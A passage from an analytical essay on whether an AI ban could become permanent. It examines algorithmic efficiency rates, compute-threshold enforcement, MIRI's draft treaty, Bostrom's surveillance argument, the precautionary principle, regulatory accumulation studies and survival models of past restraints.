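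A better measure of whether restraint outlasts its reason is how long it continues after the reason ends. In Europe, the five governments said they wanted labelling rules, and approvals restarted a month after the rules took effect. For recombinant DNA, the first relaxation came perhaps a year or two after the reason ended, and the rest took several more years. Kenya lifted its ban almost nine years after the rat study was retracted. Whaling scientists had a formula for cautious catch limits by 1994, but the moratorium is still in force 32 years later.

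Even this measure depends on who decides what the reason was. Small farmers were among those who went to court in Kenya. They feared that foreign seed companies would control what they planted, and the retraction of a study about rats did not address that fear.

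## Enforcing a ban as the technology gets cheaper

Governments can enforce a ban on whaling or nuclear power by watching a fairly small number of ships and building sites. This would be much harder if anyone could build a reactor in a garage. Matthew Barnett's 2023 argument against an indefinite pause on AI rests partly on the expectation that advanced AI will move in that direction. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, a system of a given ability gets cheaper to build. A ban that at first covered a few companies with enormous data centres would fail unless governments later extended their monitoring to universities, then small firms and eventually individuals.

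### How fast the gap closes

Suppose a ban limits how many calculations anyone may use to train an AI system, and a dangerous system needs G times the limit. If better methods divide that requirement by g every year, a dangerous system will fit under the limit after

T = ln G / ln g

years. If a dangerous system needs 100 times the permitted computing and methods improve threefold a year, the gap closes in about 4 years. If methods improve only 1.3-fold a year, it takes about 18.

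Making the limit ten times lower would add only about two years at the threefold annual rate. Slowing research helps much more, but any steady rate of progress eventually closes the gap. Even at 1 percent a year, a hundredfold gap would close in about 460 years.

Methods can't keep improving forever, and the dilemma disappears if they stop improving while dangerous systems still need more computing than the ban allows. Nobody knows the least computing such a system could need. Barnett used the human brain as a guide. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ in its first thirty years, and that much computing cost about $1 million in 2023. The comparison is loose because evolution did much of the brain's preparation before birth, and because a system far more capable than a person might need more computing.

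Cheaper chips don't reduce the number of calculations a system needs, but they reduce the price. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year. (Barnett, who is not Matthew Barnett, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, which wants superintelligence banned for now.) If methods also improve threefold a year, the cost of training a given system falls almost fourfold each year.

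### Newer estimates of the rate

The threefold rate comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. Most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into one scale of ability, gives a central estimate of sixfold. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold from recent models, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

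| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed for training | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 2.6 to 6.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (probably 2 to 50) | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI | 20-fold (probably 2 to 200) | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

These numbers are uncertain because companies often don't publish how much computing they used, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by almost a factor of ten. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found estimates of efficiency progress that differed by an order of magnitude.

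MIRI's figure is the least suitable for a ban on something nobody has built yet. It measures how quickly developers catch up with a level of ability that someone has already reached, which they can do by copying published methods and training their systems on the answers of stronger ones. If no superintelligent system existed, developers would have nothing to copy, so they would probably close the gap more slowly.

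### Building a system and running it

The cost of using AI is also falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about fivefold a year two years later.

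The figure of 13 doesn't belong in the formula above because Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to run an already trained system. That price also depends on competition and profit margins, and it excludes the cost of training the next system.

Using AI is also much harder to police than training it. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a frontier system may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that fit on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Once a dangerous system exists, a ban has to cover everyone who might have a copy. Deleting the original would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

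Peter Barnett concludes that governments should prepare early, for example by tracking chips, so that they can still restrain AI if they later decide to. The same facts matter to anyone worried about permanent restraint, because a ban adopted before dangerous systems exist could work by monitoring data centres, while one adopted afterwards would either be much more intrusive or be more likely to fail.

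### If governments let the ban fail

If governments refuse to extend their monitoring, small developers break the ban one after another, and it ends in practice even if no one repeals it. American controls on encryption ended in roughly this way in the 1990s.

Matthew Barnett compares enforcing an AI ban to trying to eliminate tax havens. Most governments would like to close them, but a small country can attract so much money by undercutting other countries' tax rates that some always do. He expects a country that broke an AI ban to gain far more than any tax haven does.

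A ban can also be leaky, limiting a technology without eliminating it. Many governments have prohibited cocaine for about a century without stopping its sale or putting every citizen under constant watch. A leaky ban on AI could keep the technology out of hospitals and large companies, which have too much to lose by breaking the law, while small groups carried on with it in private. That would slow economic growth, but the knowledge would survive, and a government that lifted the ban could revive the industry quickly.

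A ban that fails in any of these ways can't cause permanent stagnation, but its failure may lead to the disaster it was meant to prevent. Some governments might extend their monitoring to avoid that.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for very extensive monitoring comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and doesn't depend on AI. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

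Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. Making a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Governments could have banned research in nuclear physics, but students would have worked out the secret themselves, and governments could not have removed all the glass and metal from the world.

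Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

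- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

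Ordinary policing would fail because of the last feature. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them tried to destroy a city and police stopped 99.9 percent, the rest would still destroy eight cities. States would therefore have to catch people while they were still preparing, which Bostrom calls preventive policing.

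To show what this might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag has cameras and microphones, and software interprets the recordings live. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send the police. Stopping states as well as individuals would also require much stronger global governance.

Bostrom says little about the disadvantages of such a system because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He does acknowledge that a tyrant could readily use a surveillance system built for protection. He also notes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, political progress might end, because nobody could try an alternative and show that it worked better. He concludes only that the risk of black balls counts in favour of stronger surveillance and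 policing, and that other considerations may outweigh that risk.

Bostrom proposes surveillance so that people can go on inventing things while preventive policing stops the few who would misuse them. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and says it would itself be an existential catastrophe, which he calls "permanent stagnation". But a government with such a surveillance system could also use it to enforce a ban, even after the reason for the ban had passed. No small developer could then end the ban, so this is the branch of Barnett's dilemma that leads towards permanence.

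The falling cost of using AI also makes this branch cheaper. In the past, a state that wanted to listen to everybody needed an enormous number of listeners. If software can do most of the listening and its price falls several-fold a year, money will soon stop being much of an obstacle.

### The restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's Technical Governance Team tried to design a ban that avoids both outcomes. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. The draft limits training by the total number of calculations:

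| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits are low by current standards. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the upper limit. The first was GPT-4. People could keep using existing systems, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

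Governments would enforce the limits mainly by monitoring chips. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which are specialised AI chips, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that much capacity. Inspectors would check that the chips ran existing systems and did not train forbidden ones. They would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and a factory that refused monitoring would have to close.

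A developer planning a training run between the two limits would have to report its code and data and get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Members could demand inspections at short notice and would use their own intelligence services to look for hidden projects. They could impose sanctions on a state or group trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, attack its facilities.

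The drafters recognise that chip limits alone would soon run into Barnett's dilemma. If methods improve threefold a year, inspectors must each year monitor clusters a third as large as the year before to maintain the same protection. The limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would reach an ordinary home computer about one to two years after that. The drafters doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that it would not be morally desirable anyway.

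They therefore want to stop the methods from improving. The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the computing power it needs, as well as research on more efficient AI chips. Some of this work would be illegal, and some would need review by an international technical body. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would still be allowed. Members would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

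This would mean monitoring a profession instead of perhaps billions of computers. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, a tiny fraction of those who would wear Bostrom's tags. But Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that halting progress in methods would take an unprecedented global monitoring system and a police force to stop what is ordinarily free speech. Publishing an idea about how to train a model would often be an offence, and researchers would have to accept interviews about their work for as long as the ban lasted.

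The drafters admit that a government could misuse these powers, but they think the current course carries a much greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligent system that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and suggest safeguards such as joint control by several countries. Their comparison of the two risks is reasonable for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less reassuring about what would happen to the monitoring decades later, once the inspectors had become an established institution.

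### Would methods keep improving?

AI Impacts doubts that the monitoring would have to grow so much. It expects progress in methods to "dramatically slow down" during a long pause, because investors and talented people would move to other industries. If the rate of progress fell from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, a hundredfold gap would last more than four times as long.

Some evidence suggests that if companies stopped training ever larger systems, much of what looks like progress in AI methods might stop too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traced most of the measured gains from better methods to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The switch to the transformer helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. An earlier estimate put the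 total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small runs it may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year.

That low rate might not apply under MIRI's draft, because the small runs used about 10¹⁶ calculations and the draft would allow a hundred million times as many. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in the computing used to train them, and thinks better training data is the more likely explanation.

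In a 2025 study, Peter Barnett tested more directly whether limits on computing would hold back research. He listed 36 improvements used in two families of open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing it took to develop each one. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them, and a quarter needed almost no computing. The estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used a lot of computing, but researchers under a limit would probably also have found ways to use less. Barnett concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically.

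The study doesn't contradict AI Impacts, because the people who invented these techniques worked in a booming field where a good idea could be worth a lot of money. A worldwide ban would remove much of that reward, but companies could still profit from making permitted systems cheaper to run, and some of that work might also make training more efficient.

AI could weaken the reply. Companies report that AI systems already speed up their research. If those systems could do most of the research, losing human talent would matter less, and a rule that relied on interviewing researchers would miss much of the work. In Tadepalli's model, AI kept accelerating its own progress without additional chips or human researchers in 49 percent of simulations. The main uncertainty was again how fast efficiency improves. MIRI's drafters want their treaty in force before AI can automate research, partly for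 this reason.

### Chokepoints and past bans

The concentrated chip industry gives governments more time. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them and only ASML builds the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. Peter Barnett expects tracking new chips to be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature. A government can inspect a few factories without spying on its citizens. Such inspections work only while a dangerous system needs many specialised chips, so the industry's concentration delays Barnett's dilemma but does not remove it.

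AI Impacts also argues that past bans have held without a police state. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, it typically doesn't move to another country. Preventing a technology from being invented is therefore easier than preventing it from spreading. AI Impacts concedes that AI differs in some ways, since researchers can work remotely and send a finished system anywhere as software.

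Most of the bans AI Impacts lists did not face a steep fall in costs, but a few restraints did. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium with about a fiftieth of the electricity that older plants needed, and Pakistan used them to make material for its bomb. Governments responded by tightening export controls and, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, by expanding inspection rights. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. CRISPR made gene editing much cheaper from 2012, yet He Jiankui's experiment is still the only confirmed case in which edited embryos became children. Producing a child from an edited embryo still requires a fertility clinic and willing parents, which are much harder to find than a computer.

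In these cases governments added inspections and criminal penalties, and with encryption they gave up. They never put whole populations under surveillance to stop a technology from spreading. But none of these governments believed that a single violation could kill everyone. A government that believed this about AI would have a much stronger reason to keep extending its monitoring and less reason to end it when the danger seemed to have passed.

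## From one forbidden technology to stagnation in general

A government that policed every computer to enforce a ban on AI would still have stopped only one technology. To end progress, the ban would also have to hold back medicine, energy, farming and everything else. That could happen because other fields depend on AI, because officials come to treat every new technology with the same caution, or because the ban adds to other rules that together make it too expensive to try anything new.

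### After 1978

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on muddling along, thinks a halt in one field normally doesn't spread to others. Someone told in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023 might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, because nuclear power was supposed to be the power of the future. Instead, reactors became too expensive to build, and other industries kept growing. The American economy roughly tripled over those 45 years, while personal computers, mobile phones, the web and cheap DNA sequencing came into use.

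Heninger admits that the dates are a little unfair. Construction of one plant began in 1978 and ended in the 1980s. Work on the reactor that opened in 2023 began only in 2013, and work on another, which opened in 2016, began in 1973. He also thinks nuclear regulation probably did slow American growth.

The example is also weak because the United States lost only the reactors it would have built later, and coal and gas plants could make the same electricity. Utilities finished dozens of reactors they had already started, so American nuclear output was nearly three times as high in 2023 as in 1978.

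Heninger was responding to much darker forecasts. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that people would either make advanced AI go well or wait for an asteroid to hit. Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million over the next century, so Heninger assumes that Altman was using the asteroid to stand for all such dangers.

Scott Alexander makes a more specific forecast, a better-than-even chance of death or severe decline within a century if AI never arrives. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he writes that genetic enhancement is the only other technology he knows of that could prevent this, and he thinks it is even easier to ban, so his fear is of losing both technologies.

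Heninger replies that people can work directly on engineered pandemics, slow growth and bad institutions, and that none of these has close to a 50 percent chance of causing ruin. He expects the median person to be much richer in a hundred years even without advanced AI. He cites Ord's estimate of about one in thirty for pandemics. But Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, while Alexander's figure includes a decline like Venezuela's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

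In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose fears a world government. Heninger replies by pointing to past bans that held without one. Alexander also thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship here, because when global treaties fail, they usually go unsigned or don't work.

### How much of growth a field supplies

Heninger suspects that people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate AI because software dominates their local economy, much as people in Detroit in 1950 probably overrated cars. The information sector, including traditional media, makes up 5.5 percent of American GDP.

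A small sector can still supply a large part of growth. If a sector makes up 5.5 percent of the economy and grows by 10 percent a year, it adds 0.55 percentage points to national growth, more than a quarter of the total when the economy grows by 2 percent.

The share of growth decides how much a halt costs. Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year, and a ban permanently removes the part that one field supplies:

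| Share of growth lost | Growth that remains | Output after 45 years (start = 1) | Shortfall | Delay in reaching 2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.44 | None | None |
| One tenth | 1.8% | 2.23 | 8% | 5 years |
| Half | 1% | 1.56 | 36% | 45 years |
| Nine tenths | 0.2% | 1.09 | 55% | About 400 years |

Losing a field that supplies a tenth of growth delays everyone by about five years, which few people would notice. If the field supplies nine tenths, output grows only 9 percent in 45 years, which is close to general stagnation.

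The table assumes that nothing replaces the lost field. Investors and engineers would move to other work, which makes the loss smaller. But a field may also supply ideas that lead to growth elsewhere. Between 1945 and 1980, Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, produced the transistor, the photovoltaic cell, information theory and the Unix operating system. Its research community fragmented after an antitrust case broke up the monopoly. Heninger thinks it plausible that some technologies were never invented as a result, but nobody can say which ones, so no growth statistic would include them.

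### Where AI falls

AI at first appears to be close to the bottom row already. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up about 4 percent of GDP. Much of that money went into data centres for AI.

That figure exaggerates the economy's dependence on AI. American companies import a lot of the equipment, and imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have invested more. The figure also measures spending on AI, not what AI does for the rest of the economy. A ban that stopped the spending would probably cause a recession, but economies usually recover from recessions.

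The stronger argument for dependence is about the future. Suppose AI did raise growth tenfold, as simple models predict, so that an economy would grow by 20 percent a year with it and by 2 percent without it. A ban would remove nine tenths of that growth, and after 45 years output would be more than 99 percent lower than it would have been with AI. But output would still have risen 2.4-fold, as in the table's top row, so the economy would have given up most of its potential growth without stagnating.

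For a ban to cause stagnation in the strict sense, AI would first have to replace the older sources of growth. If laboratories handed nearly all their research to AI and stopped training scientists, a later ban could leave them with few other ways to do research. But most proposals would let people keep using existing systems, so the laboratories would still have the tools they had when the ban began.

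Those tools may be enough for years of growth. In an interview that Reed (2026) recorded in June, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, described a "massive product overhang", meaning that businesses have barely begun to learn what current models can do. Irving expects that people would keep finding better ways to use these models even if developers trained no new ones for ten years. He admits that a halt would involve a trade-off, because stronger models would do more, probably at lower cost.

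Reed asked why, if the overhang is so large, it was not already showing up in growth statistics. Irving pointed to the heavy use of coding systems and to his own steady improvement at working with models. This is reasonable evidence that adoption is incomplete, but it is little help in estimating how much growth is still to come. Irving also has a reason to hope that a halt would do little harm, since he expects superintelligence within two to three years and wants governments to slow its development now.

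Better chips would also help keep growth going during a pause. Belrose notes that most pause proposals would not restrict chip research, and that existing models become more useful when they have more computing power to check and compare their own answers. At the rate she cites, with price-performance doubling every 2.5 years, a given budget would buy 16 times as much computing after a decade, though she counts this hardware overhang as a danger.

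If AI development stopped, firms could still grow by adopting existing models, but that would only postpone the loss. If current AI could eventually raise output by 20 percent, and firms took ten years to make full use of it, growth would be about 1.8 percentage points higher each year for that decade and no higher afterward. This would offset much of the output lost to a ten-year pause, but little of the output lost to a permanent ban.

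The breadth of the ban also matters. Scientists, game players and robot makers all use the kinds of chip that train AI. A ban could start with a few giant data centres, but if governments kept extending it as AI became cheaper to build, it could cover a much larger share of growth, even if nobody wanted to stop anything except AI.

### Better safe than sorry

A ban might also set a precedent. If uncertainty about the danger was reason enough to stop AI, officials could give the same reason for stopping the next technology. Lawyers call this idea the precautionary principle. Germany based its environmental policy on an early version in the 1970s, and variations have since appeared in at least fourteen international documents.

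In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) distinguishes weak versions of the principle from strong ones. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the strictest version Sunstein discusses, regulators prohibit anything that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

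Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. He objects to the strong versions because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. In 2001 the American government was considering cutting the arsenic limit for drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Keeping the old limit might, in the worst case, kill more than a hundred people a year. The new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Sunstein argues that such large expenses can themselves damage people's health, so a regulator who had to avoid every possible harm could choose neither limit.

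The same reasoning would rule out both building advanced AI and banning it, because a ban might lead to the deaths of people whom better medicine could have saved. So strong precaution, applied consistently, can't justify a general halt to technology.

People seldom apply the precautionary principle consistently. Sunstein explains that they feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so an accident caused by a new machine weighs more heavily than a cure that never arrives. They also tend to think of nature as harmless and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. These habits all favour leaving things as they are. If the burden of proof falls only on new activities, the principle does give clear guidance, which is to stop them. Applied in this one-sided way, it could lead to stagnation.

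It would still have to spread from one technology to others, and Sunstein's examples suggest that caution is quite selective:

- Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef and genetically modified food, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease and blood donations.
- American rules on workplace safety were more precautionary than Sweden's.
- Americans took great precautions against terrorism and smoking but fewer against gun violence and obesity.

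Sunstein doubts that countries can plausibly be ranked from most to least precautionary. Governments have endorsed the precautionary principle much more widely than they have practised it, partly because refusing to endorse it would make a government look careless about the environment. When the European Commission adopted the principle in 2000, it also issued guidelines instructing officials to examine the costs and benefits of both action and inaction, which makes the principle much harder to use against everything.

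### Hall's account of the 1970s

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology, believes that precaution spread through a whole economy. According to Robin Hanson's summary of Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which Cochrane quotes, people used more energy every year for centuries until the 1970s. Then that growth stopped, and so did progress in the technologies that needed plentiful energy. Supersonic flight over land became illegal, nuclear power stalled, and engineers turned to saving energy instead of finding new uses for it. Hall blames regulation and an environmental movement that he compares to a state church.

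Hall thinks that under recent rules and attitudes, the private car could never have become universal. He also claims that if the earlier trend had continued, Americans would now use about thirty times as much energy per person, enough to power small flying cars.

The thirtyfold figure looks much too high. It implies growth of about 7 percent a year for fifty years. American electricity use grew at roughly that rate before 1973, but total energy use per person grew by only about 2 percent a year between 1950 and 1973. At that rate, it would less than triple in fifty years. Oil prices also roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which gave people a good reason to use less energy regardless of regulation.

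Cochrane is sympathetic to Hall, and as a pilot he has seen how rules affect small aircraft. A new light plane costs about $500,000, though it is no more complex than a car, and most models still in production date from the 1950s. Amateur-built planes don't need the same certification, and their designs are much better. Cochrane therefore blames regulation, not a lack of ideas, for the high prices and old designs.

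Cochrane is less sure whether ideas or regulation are the bottleneck for the economy as a whole, and calls the case "not yet closed". Nick Bloom and three other economists have found that each new idea takes more and more research effort to produce, which would slow growth even without regulation.

Computing is a large exception in Hall's history. It advanced faster than almost any technology ever had, and Cochrane suggests this was because, for a while, it was the only field governments left alone. On that reading, restraint in the 1970s reached several fields at once, and talented people moved to the one that was still open. A ban on AI would restrict part of computing, so it might leave them fewer places to go than the ban on supersonic flight did.

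### Rules that pile up

Regulation could also slow the whole economy even if no one feared technology. In *Regulation and Productivity Growth*, Dawson (2020) quotes the economists Michael Mandel and Diana Carew, who argue that as rules accumulate, each new one is more likely to clash with another. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict, and twenty form 190. A company might easily handle any one rule but have little time or money left for inventing things after dealing with all of them.

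Dawson and Seater (2013), in *Federal regulation and aggregate economic growth*, tried to measure the total effect in the United States. They counted the pages in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the national government's rules, for every year from 1949 to 2005. They used a statistical model, based on a theory of growth by Pietro Peretto, to estimate how changes in the number of pages and in tax rates affected output. They then asked what would have happened if the code had stayed at its 1949 length.

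They estimated that the extra regulation had reduced growth by about 2 percentage points a year. According to a column that MSCI's *Anecdote Of Note* (2014) relays, American GDP in 2011 would otherwise have been about $39 trillion higher than its actual level of about $15 trillion. The result is hard to believe because it implies that, without the new rules, the economy would have grown by more than 5 percent a year for half a century, instead of about 3.5 percent. The United States has never grown that fast for that long.

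Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used a finer measure in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020). Their data came from RegData, a project of the Mercatus Center, a pro-market research centre at George Mason University. RegData's software counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules and estimates which industries each rule affects. The team compared 22 industries from 1977 to 2012 and concluded that growing regulation had reduced annual economic growth by 0.8 percentage points.

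Dawson's update, which extends the page count to 2016, gives an estimate between the other two. The last column applies each estimate to an economy that actually grew by 2 percent a year for 45 years.

| Study | Measure of regulation | Period | Growth lost each year | Shortfall after 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawson and Seater | Pages of rules | 1949–2005 | About 2 points | 58% |
| Dawson's update | Pages of rules | 1949–2016 | 1.4 points | 46% |
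| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto | Restrictive words, by industry | 1977–2012 | 0.8 points | 30% |

Even the lowest of these estimates would be a bigger loss than nuclear power is likely to have caused. But all three rely on Peretto's work, so they are less independent than they look, and the ones based on page counts are fragile. Dawson and Seater's model of productivity had 23 parameters to fit to 57 years of data. Dawson acknowledges that a model that flexible can match accidents of history as well as real effects. His version has 15 parameters and 11 more years of data, and its estimate of the effect on productivity is half as large. In the original model, regulation appeared to do less harm as productivity slowed in the 1970s, but in Dawson's version it appears to do more.

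Another problem is that productivity growth slowed both in the 1960s and 1970s, when the code grew quickly, and after about 2000, when it grew much more slowly. Dawson suggests that the accumulated rules may have been holding productivity back by then. But if slow productivity growth counts as evidence against regulation whether the code is growing quickly or slowly, it is hard to see what would count as evidence in regulation's favour.

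Critics also object to counting rules at all. *New Study Brings Trickle Down Illogic to Regulatory Costs Estimates*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which supports stronger regulation, argues that the Mercatus model leaves out benefits. For instance, people may be more willing to start a business if financial rules protect their savings. The Regulatory Review's *Cutting Through the Rhetoric of Cutting Red Tape* (2018) calls the whole method irrational and empirically unsound. Tara Sinclair and Kathryn Vesey instead measured regulation by agency budgets and found no effect on GDP or jobs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Federal Regulations Impede Economic Growth?* (2013). Budgets are a crude measure too, because an agency with a small budget can write a very expensive rule.

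The number of rules can be a misleading measure of how much they restrict competition. *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025), a study by Canada's national statistics agency, found that the number of federal requirements rose by 37 percent between 2006 and 2021. It associates the increase with GDP growth 1.7 percentage points lower in the business sector. But a separate index of how far rules restrict competition in energy, transport and communications fell by about 70 percent between 1975 and 2018. Canadian airlines, for example, had to follow more rules on safety and the treatment of passengers, while new domestic airlines became free to compete with them.

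None of these studies shows that banning one technology causes regulations to accumulate. The American regulatory code grew to well over 150,000 pages without a ban on AI, and a ban would add very little to it. The accumulated regulations also did not stop economic growth, even if the highest estimate of their effect is right.

Governments can also cut the rules they have accumulated. In 2001, after a decade of poor growth, British Columbia adopted a regulatory budget, which limits the total number of requirements. The province has since cut its regulatory burden by close to half (Jones and McLaughlin 2023). In *Regulation and Economic Growth*, Coffey and McLaughlin (2022) compared it with the other provinces and estimated that the policy raised its growth rate by about 25 percent, which would turn 2 percent a year into 2.5. The effect on growth is uncertain, because the same government cut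 income taxes sharply in 2001 and an economy may recover from a bad decade anyway. The cut in rules is much better established, and it required only an elected provincial government that wanted to make it.

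## From decades to permanence

British Columbia changed course after one election. A permanent restraint would have to survive every election, war and change of opinion for as long as civilisation lasts, and no restraint on a modern technology is old enough to show whether that can happen. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is 63 years old, and the whaling moratorium is about 40. Heninger, of AI Impacts, thinks halts of about this length are useful evidence about a hundred-year pause on AI but much weaker evidence about a thousand-year one.

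### What fifty years can show

Suppose a restraint has the same chance of ending every year, h, however old it is. The chance that it is still in force after T years is then

S(T) = exp(−hT)

If h is 2 percent, 37 percent of restraints survive 50 years, but only about one in 22,000 survives 500. This rate and the others in these calculations are only illustrations.

Many restraints that will eventually end still last fifty years. Suppose one new restraint in a hundred is permanent and each of the other 99 has a 2 percent chance of ending each year. After fifty years, the permanent one and about 36 of the others remain, so a restraint that has lasted that long has less than a 3 percent chance of being permanent.

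Restraints may also become harder to lift with age, as experts retire and the companies that would have lobbied for a change disappear. A simple formula for this is

S(T) = 1 / (1 + T/50)

Here the yearly chance that a restraint ends starts at 2 percent and falls to 1 percent by year 50 and about 0.2 percent by year 500. Half of all restraints last at least 50 years, and 9 percent last at least 500.

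Old restraints can have a low rate of repeal even if no restraint gets harder to lift with age. If some are easy to lift from the start and others are hard, the easy ones end first, and the old ones still in force are mostly the hard ones.

Even on this curve, every restraint ends eventually. Some could last forever only if the yearly chance of ending shrank faster, for example by halving every fifty years. The table compares the three possibilities.

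| Age in years | Still in force if the chance stays at 2% | If the chance falls as in the second formula | If the chance halves every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37% | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| 500 | 0.005% | 9% | 24% |
| 10,000 | Practically none | 0.5% | 24% |

The last two columns are almost identical for the first hundred years. After that, one falls slowly towards zero, while the other levels off with nearly a quarter of restraints permanently in force. Nobody could tell which was right from a few dozen cases and a century of records.

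### Ten countries instead of one

These figures are for a restraint that depends on a single decision. If ten countries decide independently, each with a 2 percent chance of abandoning the restraint in any year, and any one of them can end it for the whole world by developing the technology, the chance that it ends is about 20 percent a year. Only 0.005 percent of such restraints would survive 50 years. With one country, the same share would survive 500 years.

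If the other nine countries always copy a leader, the chance that a restraint lasts 50 years goes back up to 37 percent. Regulators do often copy one another. If there is a one in ten chance that all ten countries move together, and they otherwise decide independently, a restraint has a 3.7 percent chance of lasting 50 years, about 800 times higher than if they were certain to decide independently.

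Copying doesn't make a restraint permanent, though, because the leader may still lift it. For permanence, something would have to push the leader's own chance of doing so towards zero too.

### Fear as a route to one authority

Under a single world authority, no independent country would remain to break the ban or show that the technology was safe. Theology aside, Peter Thiel's argument about the Antichrist is an explanation of how people might come to accept such an authority.

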